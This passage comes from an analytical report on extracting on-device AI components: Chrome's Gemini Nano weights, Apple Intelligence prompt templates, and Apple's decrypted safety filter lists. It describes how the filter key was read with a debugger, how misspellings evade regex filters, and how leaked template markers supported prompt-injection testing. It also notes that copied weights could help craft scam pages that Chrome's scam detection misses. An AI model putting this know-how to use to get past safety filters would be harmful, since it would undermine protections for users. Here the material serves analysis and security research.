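A copy of the folder would still lack some of Chrome's safeguards. Hanff found that Chrome registered four smaller models in a separate folder during the same installation. He describes them as models for checking text safety and deciding how to handle prompts. The 2024 uploads also left out Chrome's text-safety model.

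In September 2025, Google made the software around the model easier to study by giving developers direct access to LiteRT-LM, the open-source engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome. Each feature that uses the model opens its own session, which tracks the conversation and can add a LoRA adapter to the shared base model.

### No recorded action against the copies

Google does not appear to have said or done anything publicly about the copies. Its 2026 statements about weights.bin concern storage, privacy and how to remove the file.

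At least some of the Hugging Face pages stayed online for a long time. oongaboongahacker's repository was online in March 2025, and wave-on-discord's page, described as *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, was online in April 2025. A page described as *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* was still online in July 2026, about two years after the extraction, and showed no takedown notice. Each page stayed up at least until the date given, but some may have disappeared since.

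The lack of recorded action does not mean that Google consented. Google may not have noticed the copies, may have thought them too unimportant to pursue, or may have made a request that never became public. The titles made the copies easy to find, but there is no evidence that anyone responsible at Google looked for them. The uploaders could not give permission on Google's behalf. The "License" section of the July 2026 page states that the uploader owns nothing and links to Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI.

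### The dispute over Chrome's automatic download

In May 2026, weights.bin became widely known when Hanff accused Google of installing it without users' consent, in a post that PPC Land (2026) dates to 4 May. Hanff's accusation and Google's reply were about consent and disk space, not people copying the weights.

Hanff had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated privacy check of 100 websites. A program opened each page and waited five minutes, without clicking or typing. Several days later, he noticed that the profile contained about 4 GB of model files. He traced their arrival through a macOS log of file changes, which Chrome cannot edit. On 24 April, Chrome had created the model's folder, unpacked the files and moved them into place, all within 14 minutes and 28 seconds.

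This does not fit the usual process as Google describes it, in which a website's first call to the model starts the download. Gariépy found that Chrome requires a user action, such as a click, before a website can start the download, and Hanff's profile had received none, so a call from one of the websites in his check is unlikely to explain it. Hanff also found that Chrome had turned on an internal option named OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload. The most likely explanation is that Google had added a way for Chrome to download the model in advance.

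Hanff found that the same rollout controlled both the download and whether a setting for on-device AI appeared. He concluded that installation began before users could refuse. His evidence shows that Google introduced the download and the setting together, but not which reached a user first. Even if they arrived at the same moment, the setting would have been little use to someone who did not know about the download.

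Other people confirmed parts of his account. An Engadget reporter found the file on his own Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Sims reported that Chrome downloads the files again if a user deletes them (*Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model*). Chrome was not installing the model on every computer, however. Sims found that two Windows 11 computers, each a few years old, were not eligible for it.

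Hanff's main legal argument relies on Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive. The article requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. He argued the exception could not apply because Chrome works without the model and users had not asked for its AI features. His case looks strongest for people who never used those features. On Gariépy's computer, Chrome listed 12 features that could use the model and marked only scam detection as recently used.

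Sims wrote that Hanff had "formally accused" Google, apparently referring to his public accusation. In late November 2026, the summaries of Hanff's posts on That Privacy Guy mentioned formal complaints about Anthropic and Shopify, but none about Google's download. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on his argument.

He also estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from the downloads. At 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte and 0.25 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, sending 4 GB to one device emits 4 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.06 kg. His total of 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes assumes 100 million to 1 billion devices. Google has not published the number of devices, so the total is only illustrative.

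### Google's reply and the removal setting

Google replied on 6 May in a statement to Android Authority, reported in *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (Kerns, 2026). A spokesperson said Chrome had offered Gemini Nano since 2024 and used it for security features such as scam detection. Since February, Google had also been introducing a setting that let users remove the model and prevent further downloads.

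Google did not create the setting in response to Hanff, because TechRadar had already reported on it when it was available only in Canary. But in May, Kerns could not find it in Chrome on a Mac, and two days after Google's statement, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that it was missing for many people.

Parisa Tabriz, who leads Chrome at Google, also said that users could opt out, according to Hanff. Hanff replied that European law required Google to ask first. A removal setting does not settle that disagreement, even for users who had it.

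That week, Hanff pointed out on That Privacy Guy that Google had shortened the description of the setting. It had said that the models ran on the device "without sending your data to Google servers", but Google had removed those words. He suggested three possible reasons: the claim had been false, Google was changing how the feature worked, or its lawyers did not want to defend the claim.

Gariépy describes a process that could make the original wording too broad. For users who turn on Enhanced Protection, Chrome's stronger security mode, the local model can extract warning signs from a web page. Chrome may then send a summary of them to Google for a final decision on whether the page is a scam, so some information derived from the page leaves the computer. It is unknown whether Google changed the text for this reason. On 6 May, its spokesperson was still making a similar promise, telling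 Android Authority that the model worked "without sending your data to the cloud".

In August, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google's help page for Chrome users now listed requirements of about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered internet connection and a sufficiently fast computer. Google confirmed that the installed models still occupied only about 4 GB. It had already given developers a similar space requirement in 2024, when it told them Chrome needed at least 22 GB free.

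According to the same page, deleting the files by hand would not stop Chrome from downloading them again. To remove the models and prevent further downloads, users had to turn off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings.

Hamilton (2026), in *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs*, attributes much of the surprise to Google's habit of announcing the model mainly to developers. Through news articles, a much larger audience now learned what weights.bin was and where to find it. This may have made copying more likely, although the 2024 uploaders had already published the file's location and no new extraction is known to have resulted.

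### Google's open relatives of Gemini Nano

Google did not publish the weights of Gemini Nano, but it released increasingly similar models in its open Gemma family. On 20 May 2025, in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) presented Gemma 3n as Google's first open model built on a new architecture for personal devices. They said the next generation of Gemini Nano would use the same architecture and come to Android and Chrome.

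A shared architecture does not imply shared weights, and Google did not say that Gemma 3n and Gemini Nano had the same ones.

Gemma 3n came in two sizes, with 5 billion and 8 billion parameters. A technique called Per-Layer Embeddings reduces how much of the model must be in working memory at once, so the two sizes need about as much memory as ordinary models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. Google describes the two variants of Gemini Nano in Chrome as having about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, which may be these memory-based figures rather than total parameter counts.

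The size of Chrome's folder is consistent with this:

| Possible model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 4 | 2 GB |
| 4 billion weights | 8 | 4 GB |
| 8 billion weights, as in the larger Gemma 3n | 4 | 4 GB |

The 4.27 GB folder is too large for 4 billion weights at 4 bits each. Its size would match a model like the larger Gemma 3n if Google still used 4 bits per weight, as it did for the first Gemini Nano. Both version numbers that Gariépy found also begin with what appear to be dates in the summer of 2025, which is consistent with such a model. But a model with half as many weights at 8 bits each would take up the same space, so the folder's size alone is not enough to identify the model.

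Google described a closer relationship the following year. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2 April 2026) called Gemma 4 the "foundation" for the next generation of Gemini Nano. Google promised that programs written for Gemma 4 would also work with Gemini Nano 4, which would have further performance improvements. The announcement concerned Android, so it does not establish whether or when Chrome would receive the new model.

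According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, Google based the faster version of Nano 4 on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable version on Gemma 4 E4B. This suggests that Google started from Gemma 4's weights instead of only reusing its architecture, though the final weights may differ because Google may have trained or compressed the models further.

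### How much a copy is still worth

For someone who wants a small language model, Gemma 4 is a better choice than a copied Gemini Nano. Google (2026) offers it under the open Apache license and encourages developers to use it to prepare apps for Nano 4. Developers can adapt it, include it in their own products, and consult its documentation instead of having to work out an undocumented file. In 2024, hobbyists spent about three months trying to convert Gemini Nano for other programs, and their converted versions did not work.

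Google's open models reduce the reason to copy Gemini Nano, but they may also make a copy easier to use. Google published Gemma 3n, a working model that shares the architecture of the next version of Nano, so someone trying to convert that version would have a reference that hobbyists did not have in 2024.

Gemma lacks some of what Google adds to Nano. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains how Google prepares Nano for features such as summarization and proofreading on Android. Google tests each supported language with automatic measures, human raters and other language models. If the results are not good enough, it trains a LoRA adapter for that feature. Someone using Gemma would have to repeat this work, as would someone who copied only Nano's base weights.

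Google has shared some of its other improvements. Google Research's *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* describes an addition that helps Nano v3 predict several tokens at a time on Pixel 9 and 10 phones without changing the existing weights. Google had already released the same general technique for Gemma 4, so developers could benefit from it without Nano.

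A copy is most valuable to someone who needs the exact model that Chrome uses, such as an attacker trying to write a scam page that Chrome's scam detection will miss. The weights would help the attacker, as they helped people forge NeuralHash matches. Gemma might serve as a substitute, because an input that fools one model sometimes fools a closely related one, but the attacker would still have to test the page against Gemini Nano. Some misuse requires no copy. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) showed that an intruder with access to someone's computer can use Chrome's model in place.

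A researcher who wants to compare the 2024 Gemini Nano with a later version also needs a copy of the 2024 version, because Chrome no longer provides it. Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 cannot replace it, because Google introduced the architecture they share with Nano only after that version.

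## Apple Intelligence's system instructions and safety rules, read from macOS

In the summer of 2024, a Reddit user called devanxd2000 found plain-English instructions for the language model behind Apple Intelligence in the system files of a new macOS beta. A year later, a developer called BlueFalconHD decrypted and published lists of words, names and patterns that Apple Intelligence used to block or change text. Neither of them published any model weights.

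### Instructions in the first beta

Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024. The first beta, which came to Macs with macOS 15.1, dates from 29 July, judging by *Posts Tagged “Apple Intelligence”*, an index on Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog. The Verge's *‘You are a helpful mail assistant,’ and other Apple Intelligence instructions* reported the find on 5 August, so the beta had been out for at most seven days when devanxd2000 posted about it.

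AppleInsider (2024) said that it had paraphrased Apple's instructions before the June announcement. The Reddit post later gave Mac owners the location of the files, so they could read the exact wording.

The instructions were in a system folder for assets that macOS downloads separately. *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts*, by Tsai, quotes a report that the folder held 29 files named metadata.json, several of which contained instructions. The files appeared only on Macs whose owners had also signed up for the Apple Intelligence beta. Users could read them without decryption or special software but, as The Verge noted, could not alter them.

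The model's name in the files was "ajax". The press had reported in 2023 that Apple used this name internally for its language model, which helped confirm that the files were genuine.

The table summarizes six of the instructions, as reported by The Verge, MacRumors (*Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta*, 2024) and Willison (*macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, 2024).

| Task | What the instructions asked for |
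|---|---|
| Find questions in an email | Questions of up to 8 words, each with possible answers of about 2 words |
| Improve a draft reply | No more than 50 words and no invented facts |
| Summarize an email | At most three sentences and fewer than 60 words |
| Summarize messages | At most 10 words, in clauses instead of full sentences |
| Make a story from photographs | A title, chapters and captions, with nothing sad, political, religious or sexual |
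| Check a request for a picture | A verdict of safe or unsafe, plus any of 12 categories that the request violates |

The first two tasks are steps in writing one email reply. Suppose an email asks whether the recipient can come on Friday and how they will travel, and the recipient picks the short reply "Friday works". The first instruction is to find questions that this reply leaves unanswered. The model might produce "How will you travel?" with the answers "By car" and "By train". The recipient taps one, and the second instruction is to work that answer into a full reply.

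According to the first instruction, letting the recipient choose will reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. This design is sensible because a person supplies the missing fact, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

Most of the attention went to a cruder measure, the line "Do not hallucinate" in the second instruction. heise online's *AI* reported that some experts doubted whether a model could reliably follow it. Tsai quoted a developer who replied that such phrases had improved benchmark results, and that even a modest average improvement would justify including them. Neither side tested the phrase on Apple's model. The instruction can't give the model facts it lacks, but it might make the model stick more closely to the email it is given.

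The question-finding instruction also required the model to output only valid JSON, so that the mail program could turn the answer into buttons. Commentators cited by heise online noted that a model could break this rule too, so the program should check each answer and try again if it is invalid. Apple later offered app developers a more dependable method called guided generation, which restricts the model to a required structure as it writes. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists guided generation among its developer features.

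The photo-story instruction has its own fallback. Besides a title, the model must write a subtitle, defined as a "safer version of the title", and a generic caption for each chapter. The app can presumably show these if the first choice is unsuitable. The ban on sad stories was easy to get around. The app refused a Verge reporter's request for "images of sadness", but it made a video of people mourning, which included a picture of a dead grasshopper.

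### How a template becomes the model's input

Each instruction was part of a template, a text with gaps that the software fills in before it calls the model. The template is needed to distinguish Apple's instructions from the user's email, because the model receives both in a single sequence of tokens.

Special tokens serve this purpose. They are markers with their own entries in the model's vocabulary, and during training the model learns what they signify. The mail-reply template that Willison reproduced begins with a placeholder for the marker that opens the system's turn, and ends with a placeholder for the marker that closes a turn. A complete input for such a model usually looks like this:

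1. a marker that opens the system's turn
2. the vendor's fixed instructions
3. a marker that closes the turn
4. a marker that opens the user's turn
5. the user's material, such as an email and a draft reply
6. a marker that closes the turn
7. a marker that opens the model's turn, after which the model starts writing

Only the fifth part changes from one use to the next, so the software can use the same model for six different jobs by changing the second part.

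The model has learned this separation but may not maintain it if the user's material imitates the markers. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable*, knowing the template helped the developer Evan Zhou test Apple Intelligence for prompt injection, in which supplied text overrides the vendor's instructions.

Some of the files were awkward to read because they had a short code in place of each line break, as in the photo-story instruction printed in Android Authority's *Hidden prompts reveal Apple Intelligence's not-so-secret recipe* (2024). A program on the website Observable, *apple intelligence prompts* (2024), collected the templates from a copy on GitHub and restored the line breaks. By 10 August, people could use it to read the instructions in a browser without owning a Mac.

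### Instructions and adapters together

Willison had assumed that Apple used adapters for tasks such as summarization, but when he saw the instructions, he concluded that he had been wrong. He then added a correction saying that Apple might be using both, because an adapter can be trained to work with a particular instruction.

An instruction is part of the model's input, while an adapter changes the weights that process that input. To combine them, a developer might collect thousands of emails with good summaries, put the same instruction in front of every email, and train the adapter on these examples. The adapter then learns to summarize emails with that instruction present. Without it, the input would differ from everything in the adapter's training data, and the summaries might get worse.

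A 60-word limit takes one sentence to state, but the judgment about which parts of an email matter is much harder to describe, and examples convey it better. Apple's 2025 technical report confirms that individual features have their own adapters, so Willison's correction was right about the general design. Someone who gives Apple's published instructions to a different model will therefore get the same kind of output as Apple Intelligence, but not necessarily the same quality.

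### Whether Apple's software used these instructions

Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* cautioned that nobody outside Apple knew whether the files contained the live instructions. The files could have been left over from development. The refusal that The Verge's reporter received fits the photo-story instruction, but a separate filter could have caused it. Zhou's test is better evidence because the markers he used from the published template had the effect he expected. At least the template's format was therefore probably in use for rewriting text.

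It is also uncertain which model received each instruction, because Apple Intelligence handles some requests on the user's machine and sends others to Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers designed to process data without storing it. The Verge took the instructions to be for the model on the user's machine. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) recorded which features used the servers in macOS 15.4. Proofreading, rewriting and automatic email previews ran on the Mac. Smart Reply, Apple's name for suggested mail replies, and the email summaries that a user asks for used the servers.

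Apple may have divided the work differently in the first beta, several versions earlier. Still, finding an instruction on a Mac doesn't prove that the model using it runs there.

### No documented response to the first find

Apple does not appear to have commented on the instructions, whose wording MacRumors published on 6 August without a statement from the company.

There is also no documented case of Apple changing the files because of the find. Apple later reorganized its AI assets in macOS Tahoe, the version after Sequoia, adding ten AI cryptexes and removing five, according to The Eclectic Light Company. One of the additions supports language instructions for images. These changes came more than a year after the Reddit post and affected many kinds of components, so they look like ordinary development.

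Apple has left other instructions readable since then. SourcePulse's *xcode-26-system-prompts* describes a public archive of instruction templates from version 26.3 of Xcode, Apple's program for writing apps, for tasks such as editing and generating code. Apple may treat Xcode differently from macOS because it is a tool for developers, but the archive is evidence against a general policy of hiding such text.

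By 2025, Apple was also teaching outside developers to write instructions of this kind. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk from its annual developer conference, covers how to design them for the model at the center of Apple Intelligence. Apple therefore probably had little reason to regard its own instructions as valuable secrets.

### The encrypted rules

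Apple took more care to hide its safety rules, which it encrypted. BlueFalconHD published a decrypted set in a GitHub repository named apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted. Hacker News Highlights' *7.7.25* (2025) lists the repository among the top ten posts on the Hacker News forum on 7 July 2025. It is unclear when Apple first delivered the encrypted files or how long they stayed unread.

The rules are stored in files separate from the models, although the post's title said that the filters came from Apple Intelligence "models". Ordinary software applies the rules to text entering or leaving a model, so Apple can add a word to a list without retraining anything. Someone who copied only the model's weights would not get the rules, just as the people who copied Gemini Nano did not get Chrome's text-safety model.

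The Mac has to decrypt the rules before it can use them, which is the same weakness encrypted models have. To read a list of rules, Apple's safety software calls a function in an undocumented Apple library. The function obtains the key, decrypts the file and returns the readable rules, so the key is briefly in memory.

A debugger pauses another program and shows the contents of its memory. Developers use debuggers to find mistakes in their own software, but debuggers also work on other people's software if the operating system permits it. BlueFalconHD used one to observe the key as Apple's software obtained it. A short script could then use the key to decrypt the rule files without Apple's software.

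macOS normally blocks debuggers from Apple's own programs through System Integrity Protection, the safeguard that Jack Cook had turned off to watch the keyboard model's predictions. The owner of a Mac may turn it off, at the cost of making the machine much less secure. Dittmar and colleagues did this on a Mac mini and followed the messages between the programs that make up Apple Intelligence. With a debugger, they also read secret access tokens from one of Apple's background programs as it fetched them. Their work shows that the problem isn't peculiar to the safety rules. Any secret that software on the Mac must use is open to an owner who is prepared to lower the machine's defenses.

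Heavier obfuscation can make extraction harder, as Pastuszak found when he tried to decrypt a Core ML model. According to BlueFalconHD, Apple uses an unrelated mechanism for the safety rules, and the functions that read them have "Obfuscation" in their name. So Apple's engineers may have meant only to keep lists of slurs from appearing in plain text on people's computers, without expecting to stop a determined owner.

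### How the rules work

The repository sorts the rules into folders. Each folder's name shows whether its rules check the input or the output and which feature they apply to, such as summarization, code writing or the iPhone's camera-based search. A word can therefore be forbidden in one feature and allowed in another.

The simplest rules list exact phrases that cause the software to reject a text. Others replace one phrase with another. An older file format could only make replacements, and in one such file, the name of a racist caricature doll becomes "test complete". A newer format allows more complicated rules, including patterns known as regular expressions, each of which can match many different strings of characters. The pattern for a former British prime minister is:

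`(?i)\bBoris\s+Johnson\b`

The first code makes the pattern ignore capitalization. \b matches the edge of a word, and \s+ matches one or more spaces. The table shows how the pattern treats some variations.

| Text | Match? |
|---|---|
| BORIS JOHNSON | Yes |
| boris    johnson | Yes |
| BorisJohnson | No, because there is no space |
| Mr Johnson | No, because the first name is missing |
| B0ris Johnson, with a zero | No, because one character differs |

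As the last row suggests, someone can get past a pattern by misspelling a name, and a language model will often still understand who is meant. Output rules partly make up for this, because they can still catch the name if the model spells it correctly in its answer.

Patterns are also easy to get wrong. In one pattern meant to catch an offensive term, Apple had put \b inside square brackets, where Apple's documentation for regular expressions says it means a backspace character rather than a word boundary. Read that way, the pattern matches only if a digit or backspace comes directly before the term and a digit, capital letter or backspace comes directly after it. It would miss the term in almost any normal sentence.

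BlueFalconHD confirmed that the rules were active by entering matching phrases through Apple's Shortcuts automation app and through the software that lets other companies' apps use Apple's on-device model. The rules therefore affect other companies' apps as well as Apple's own features.

The lists are only the first check. According to BlueFalconHD, a separate safety model runs after them, catches much more and is harder to remove from the system. Comparing text with a list takes very little computing power, and Apple doesn't have to load the safety model for text that a list rejects. BlueFalconHD had not worked out the model's structure but believed that it combined a language model with some form of text classification. The 2024 instruction for sorting picture requests into safe and unsafe describes a similar job, though nobody has shown that the two are connected.

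### Lists for different regions

Apple wrote separate lists for some languages and regions. The German lists block the word "Führer", with and without the umlaut. A list for Italy includes the names of most countries, for no obvious reason. The list marked CN, presumably for China, has many sexual and some religious terms, but fewer political terms than readers expected.

The names of politicians attracted the most comment. One list includes the British prime ministers Boris Johnson, Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, along with leading politicians from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa. Another, for Spanish, includes the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In the CN file, Apple misspelled the surname of Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, as "Arden", so that rule doesn't match her name.

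Some readers saw these lists as political censorship. The British names include both Conservative and Labour politicians, which counts against a simple party bias. Apple has not explained the choice, but it may have wanted to avoid headlines about something its model had written about a politician. A list of names is a crude filter because it goes out of date as politicians come and go, and it treats an actor the same as a prime minister with the same name.

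The rules apply to Apple Intelligence's input and output. They do not stop anyone from typing a politician's name in a message or document.

### Misunderstandings

In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, a commenter first thought the files were models, similar to NeuralHash, that Apple uses to find and report illegal material on people's devices. The commenter corrected the post after another user explained that the files belonged to Apple's AI assistant. The rules only block or change text and do not report users to anyone.

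The phrase "granular mango serpent" puzzled many people because it appears in many of the lists. Its initials probably stand for "generative model safety", though one person suggested that it might be a hidden code for a forbidden phrase. A rule in the code-writing feature has a similar phrase, whose initials spell "xcode". Apple's testers apparently wanted phrases that no real document would contain, so that they could check whether a list had loaded without affecting anyone's work. BlueFalconHD agreed with this reading. When one reader typed the mango phrase in Apple's Notes app and asked for a rewrite, Apple Intelligence refused.

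Apple's software applied the other rules as well, so the collection was not all test data, though the test phrases led someone else to suspect that it was.

A third misunderstanding concerned a set of rules that corrects the capitalization of Apple's product names and rejects many expressions for dying and killing. Several readers thought Apple was trying to suppress the subject of death. But the folder's name contains the word "proactive", which suggests that the rules cover summaries the user has not requested, such as those of incoming notifications. One reader found that Apple's Writing Tools, which summarize text on request, readily produced summaries containing the word "death".

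If that interpretation is correct, the rules are meant to spare people from reading news of a death reduced to a few brisk words. In 2024, a man learned from an automatic summary that his girlfriend was leaving him. The patterns are broad enough to also catch harmless expressions, such as "execute" in a message about software, but a false match in a notification probably does little harm because the phone can show the original message.

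One reader noticed that the lists did not include "unalive", a word that young people use online to avoid filters for "kill" and "suicide". The safety model may still block this and other unlisted wordings in some contexts, so the published rules are of limited help to someone trying to evade Apple's safeguards.

### Apple's silence about the rules

Apple is also not known to have commented publicly on BlueFalconHD's repository. The company's technical report, dated the same month, mentions content filtering and evaluation for individual regions among its safeguards. This fits the files' contents, but Apple was describing its general approach, not responding to their publication.

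There is also no record that Apple changed how it stores or encrypts the rules as a result. A new key would help only until someone observed it the same way. Apple could keep the lists secret by checking text on its servers, but on-device features would then need an internet connection and would have to send Apple text that now stays on the Mac.

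## The weights and adapters of Apple's on-device language model

The people who published Apple's instructions and safety rules did not publish the language model those files govern. No copy of the model's weights taken from iOS or macOS is known to be public, nor is any copy of the adapters that specialize it or the image generator Apple shipped with it. But outsiders did get the language model's weights in 2025, when Apple gave developers a version they could run on their own computers.

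### The models of 2024 and 2025

When Apple announced the first model in June 2024, outsiders knew little about it except that it had about 3 billion weights. In *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release*, an analysis published that week, Trail of Bits guessed that the model derived from OpenELM, an earlier family of small Apple models, although their vocabularies differed in size.

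Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, gave a different origin. Apple had trained a model with 6.4 billion weights from scratch and then pruned it, removing its least important parts. Apple continued training the smaller network with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions.

The finished model had 26 layers and represented each token with 3,072 numbers. Its vocabulary had 49,000 tokens, so the table that turns tokens into numbers contained 49,000 × 3,072, or about 0.15 billion, weights. The other parts had 2.58 billion, for a total of 2.73 billion. Unlike the keyboard model that Jack Cook examined, this one used a single table for both input and output.

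The 2025 report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a redesigned model of about the same size, with a vocabulary enlarged to 150,000 tokens to cover more languages. A separate network of 300 million weights processes images, so someone who copied only the language weights would get a model that could handle text but not images.

In an ordinary language model, each layer calculates two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and stores them for use in processing later tokens. In Apple's 2025 model, only the first 62.5% of the layers do this. The rest reuse the keys and values of earlier layers, which saves memory and makes the first word of an answer appear sooner. A program written for an ordinary model would try to load arrays that Apple's model doesn't have, so anyone who copied the weights would need to know about this design to use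 them.

### What compression leaves for a copier

Apple compressed the first model to an average of 3.5 bits per weight, according to Trail of Bits. At that rate, 2.73 billion weights fill about 1.2 GB, compared with 5.5 GB at 16 bits each.

The method, called palettization, sorts similar weights into clusters, replaces the weights in each cluster with one representative value, and lists these values in a small table. The file then records only each weight's position in the table. With 4 bits per weight, the table has 16 entries. Anyone copying the model needs both the positions and the right table, because position 3 might mean 0.02 in one part of the model and −0.11 in another. Apple's 2024 report, as quoted in dgcnz's public notes on machine-learning papers, mentions groups of 16 columns or rows, so a single matrix could have many tables.

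In 2025, Apple went down to 2 bits for most weights, which allows only four values. Apple's 2025 report says that training went best with the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Apple multiplies these by a scale s, which it sets for each array of weights:

s = f × (largest weight in the array, ignoring its sign) ÷ 1.5

Training adjusts the factor f. Suppose the largest weight in an array is 0.06. If f is 1, s is 0.04 and the four allowed values are −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. If f is 0.5, the allowed values are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The table shows the effect on four weights.

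| Original weight | Stored value, f = 1 | Stored value, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −0.012 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.028 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The smaller scale represents the first three weights well but badly distorts the fourth. This is often a good tradeoff because most weights in a typical network are close to zero.

As with Gemini Nano, the rounding can't be undone. An extracted copy can still be exact, because the iPhone uses the rounded weights too. But the rounding makes it hard to train the model further. Training usually changes each weight by a tiny amount at a time, and with only four values available, rounding would erase nearly all of those changes. The practical solution is to leave the compressed weights unchanged and train an adapter, as Apple does.

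Three billion weights at 2 bits each take up 0.75 GB. The installed model takes up somewhat more because Apple used 4 bits per weight for the vocabulary table, and the adapters and image network add to the total.

### Why the base model is not the whole product

Besides specializing the model for particular features, Apple's adapters repair damage from compression. Apple's reports describe the following order:

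1. Apple trains the base model.
2. It compresses the weights and stops changing them.
3. It trains a LoRA adapter to recover the lost quality, using the same mixture of data as for the base model.
4. For each feature, it starts with a copy of that adapter and trains it further on the feature's own task.

A copy of the base weights alone would therefore perform worse than the model Apple's customers use. Someone who also copied the mail-summary adapter would get both the repair and the specialization, because Apple developed the specialization from the repair. But that adapter might do badly at other tasks.

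Trail of Bits criticized Apple for comparing summaries from its own model with an adapter against summaries from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini without one. The comparison was unfair to Microsoft, and because Apple's model used an adapter, the results are also a poor guide to what a copied base model could do alone.

Trail of Bits also doubted Apple's statement that compression to 3.5 bits had not reduced accuracy, because measurements of other methods showed a visible loss at that size. Those measurements did not involve Apple's recovery adapters, so they do not show whether Apple's statement is true, but they suggest that the base model needs its adapter.

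The adapters would be easy to copy once someone had decoded them, because they are small. dgcnz, in *Introducing Apple’s On Device and Server Foundation Models*, reproduces Apple's statement that an adapter of rank 16 takes up tens of megabytes at 16 bits per number. Rank is the narrow dimension of LoRA's two thin matrices, so each matrix in the base model needs 16 × (rows + columns) extra numbers. The dimensions in Apple's 2024 report allow a rough check, if the adapter covers every large matrix:

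| Matrices in each layer | Size | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Two for attention queries and outputs | 3,072 × 3,072 | 197,000 |
| Two for keys and values | 3,072 × 1,024 | 131,000 |
| Three in the feed-forward part | 3,072 × about 8,000 | 531,000 |
| Total per layer | | 859,000 |

The width of 8,000 is an estimate from the model's total size. With 26 layers, the adapter has about 22 million numbers, or 45 MB, which matches Apple's figure. That is about 4% of the compressed base model's size.

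The image generator was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Based on Apple's slides, Trail of Bits thought it had a similar arrangement, with one base model and a choice of adapters for different visual styles.

### Located, decoded and run

Outsiders have located the language model's files, which are among the disk images that The Eclectic Light Company listed for macOS 15.5. Developers have also come across the delivery system by accident. An error message posted in the Foundation Models section of Apple's developer forum reports missing files in a MobileAsset collection whose name includes "FM", presumably for Foundation Models.

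Ordinary programs cannot always read such files. One developer's Mac was missing about 269 GB of disk space that normal tools could not account for. After starting the Mac in Recovery Mode, which bypasses System Integrity Protection, the developer found and deleted 1,684 copies of a single 160 MB adapter. The adapter was the developer's own, not Apple's, and a fault in Apple's software had saved it repeatedly. As with the safety rules, a determined owner could still reach the files.

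Decoding the weights means recovering their numerical values and working out which part of the network each one belongs to. No public account describes anyone doing this with the language model or Apple's own adapters from an installed system. The same is true of the image generator, and there is no detailed public description of its files.

People have run the model many times, but only where Apple installed it. *Apfel*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, describes a tool that lets Mac users send text to the model from a command line or other chat programs. The tool passes requests to Apple's software and returns the answers, so it never handles the weights.

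| Part | Files located | Weights decoded | Run outside Apple's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model, from macOS | Yes | No known case | No known case |
| Apple's feature adapters | Yes | No known case | No known case |
| Image generator | No detailed account | No known case | No known case |
| Base language model, from Apple's toolkit | Supplied by Apple | Not needed | Yes |

The first Apple Intelligence beta reached Macs on 29 July 2024, so by early December 2026 the language model had gone more than 28 months without a known public extraction. NeuralHash was extracted after 247 days, and Gemini Nano was extracted a few weeks after it became available in Chrome.

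Apple did not necessarily protect this model much better than NeuralHash, since a researcher who had a copy might decide not to share it. Agyemang and colleagues, for instance, recovered weights from many of Apple's smaller models but published only descriptions and analyses, because the weights belong to Apple.

People also had less reason to extract Apple's language model than NeuralHash, which had alarmed them and which they wanted to test. The language model was small and general-purpose, and the person who posted about the command-line tool called the model "extremely limited" and thought open models were better in almost every way. From 2025, app developers could also call the model through Apple's software without extracting it. Anyone who wanted to study its weights could now ask Apple for them.

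### The model in Apple's training toolkit

In 2025, Apple began letting developers train adapters for their own apps. Training an adapter requires the base model, because the training software has to calculate how changes to the adapter would alter the model's output. Apple therefore had to supply a version of the weights that worked outside its operating systems.

It did so in a toolkit described on Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page. To download the toolkit, developers had to belong to the Apple Developer Program and accept the toolkit's terms. They needed further permission to include a finished adapter in a published app, but not to train or test one.

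The toolkit contained sample programs in Python, tools for packaging adapters, and what Apple called "model assets". The base model was in a PyTorch file named base-model.pt, and its tokenizer was in a separate file. The toolkit used neither Core ML nor a disk image. The programs ran on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with a graphics processor.

Apple instructed developers to give the base model a prompt and check that it answered before they trained anything, so producing text with the model on a Linux computer was a documented step. Hobbyists' conversions of Gemini Nano never produced text.

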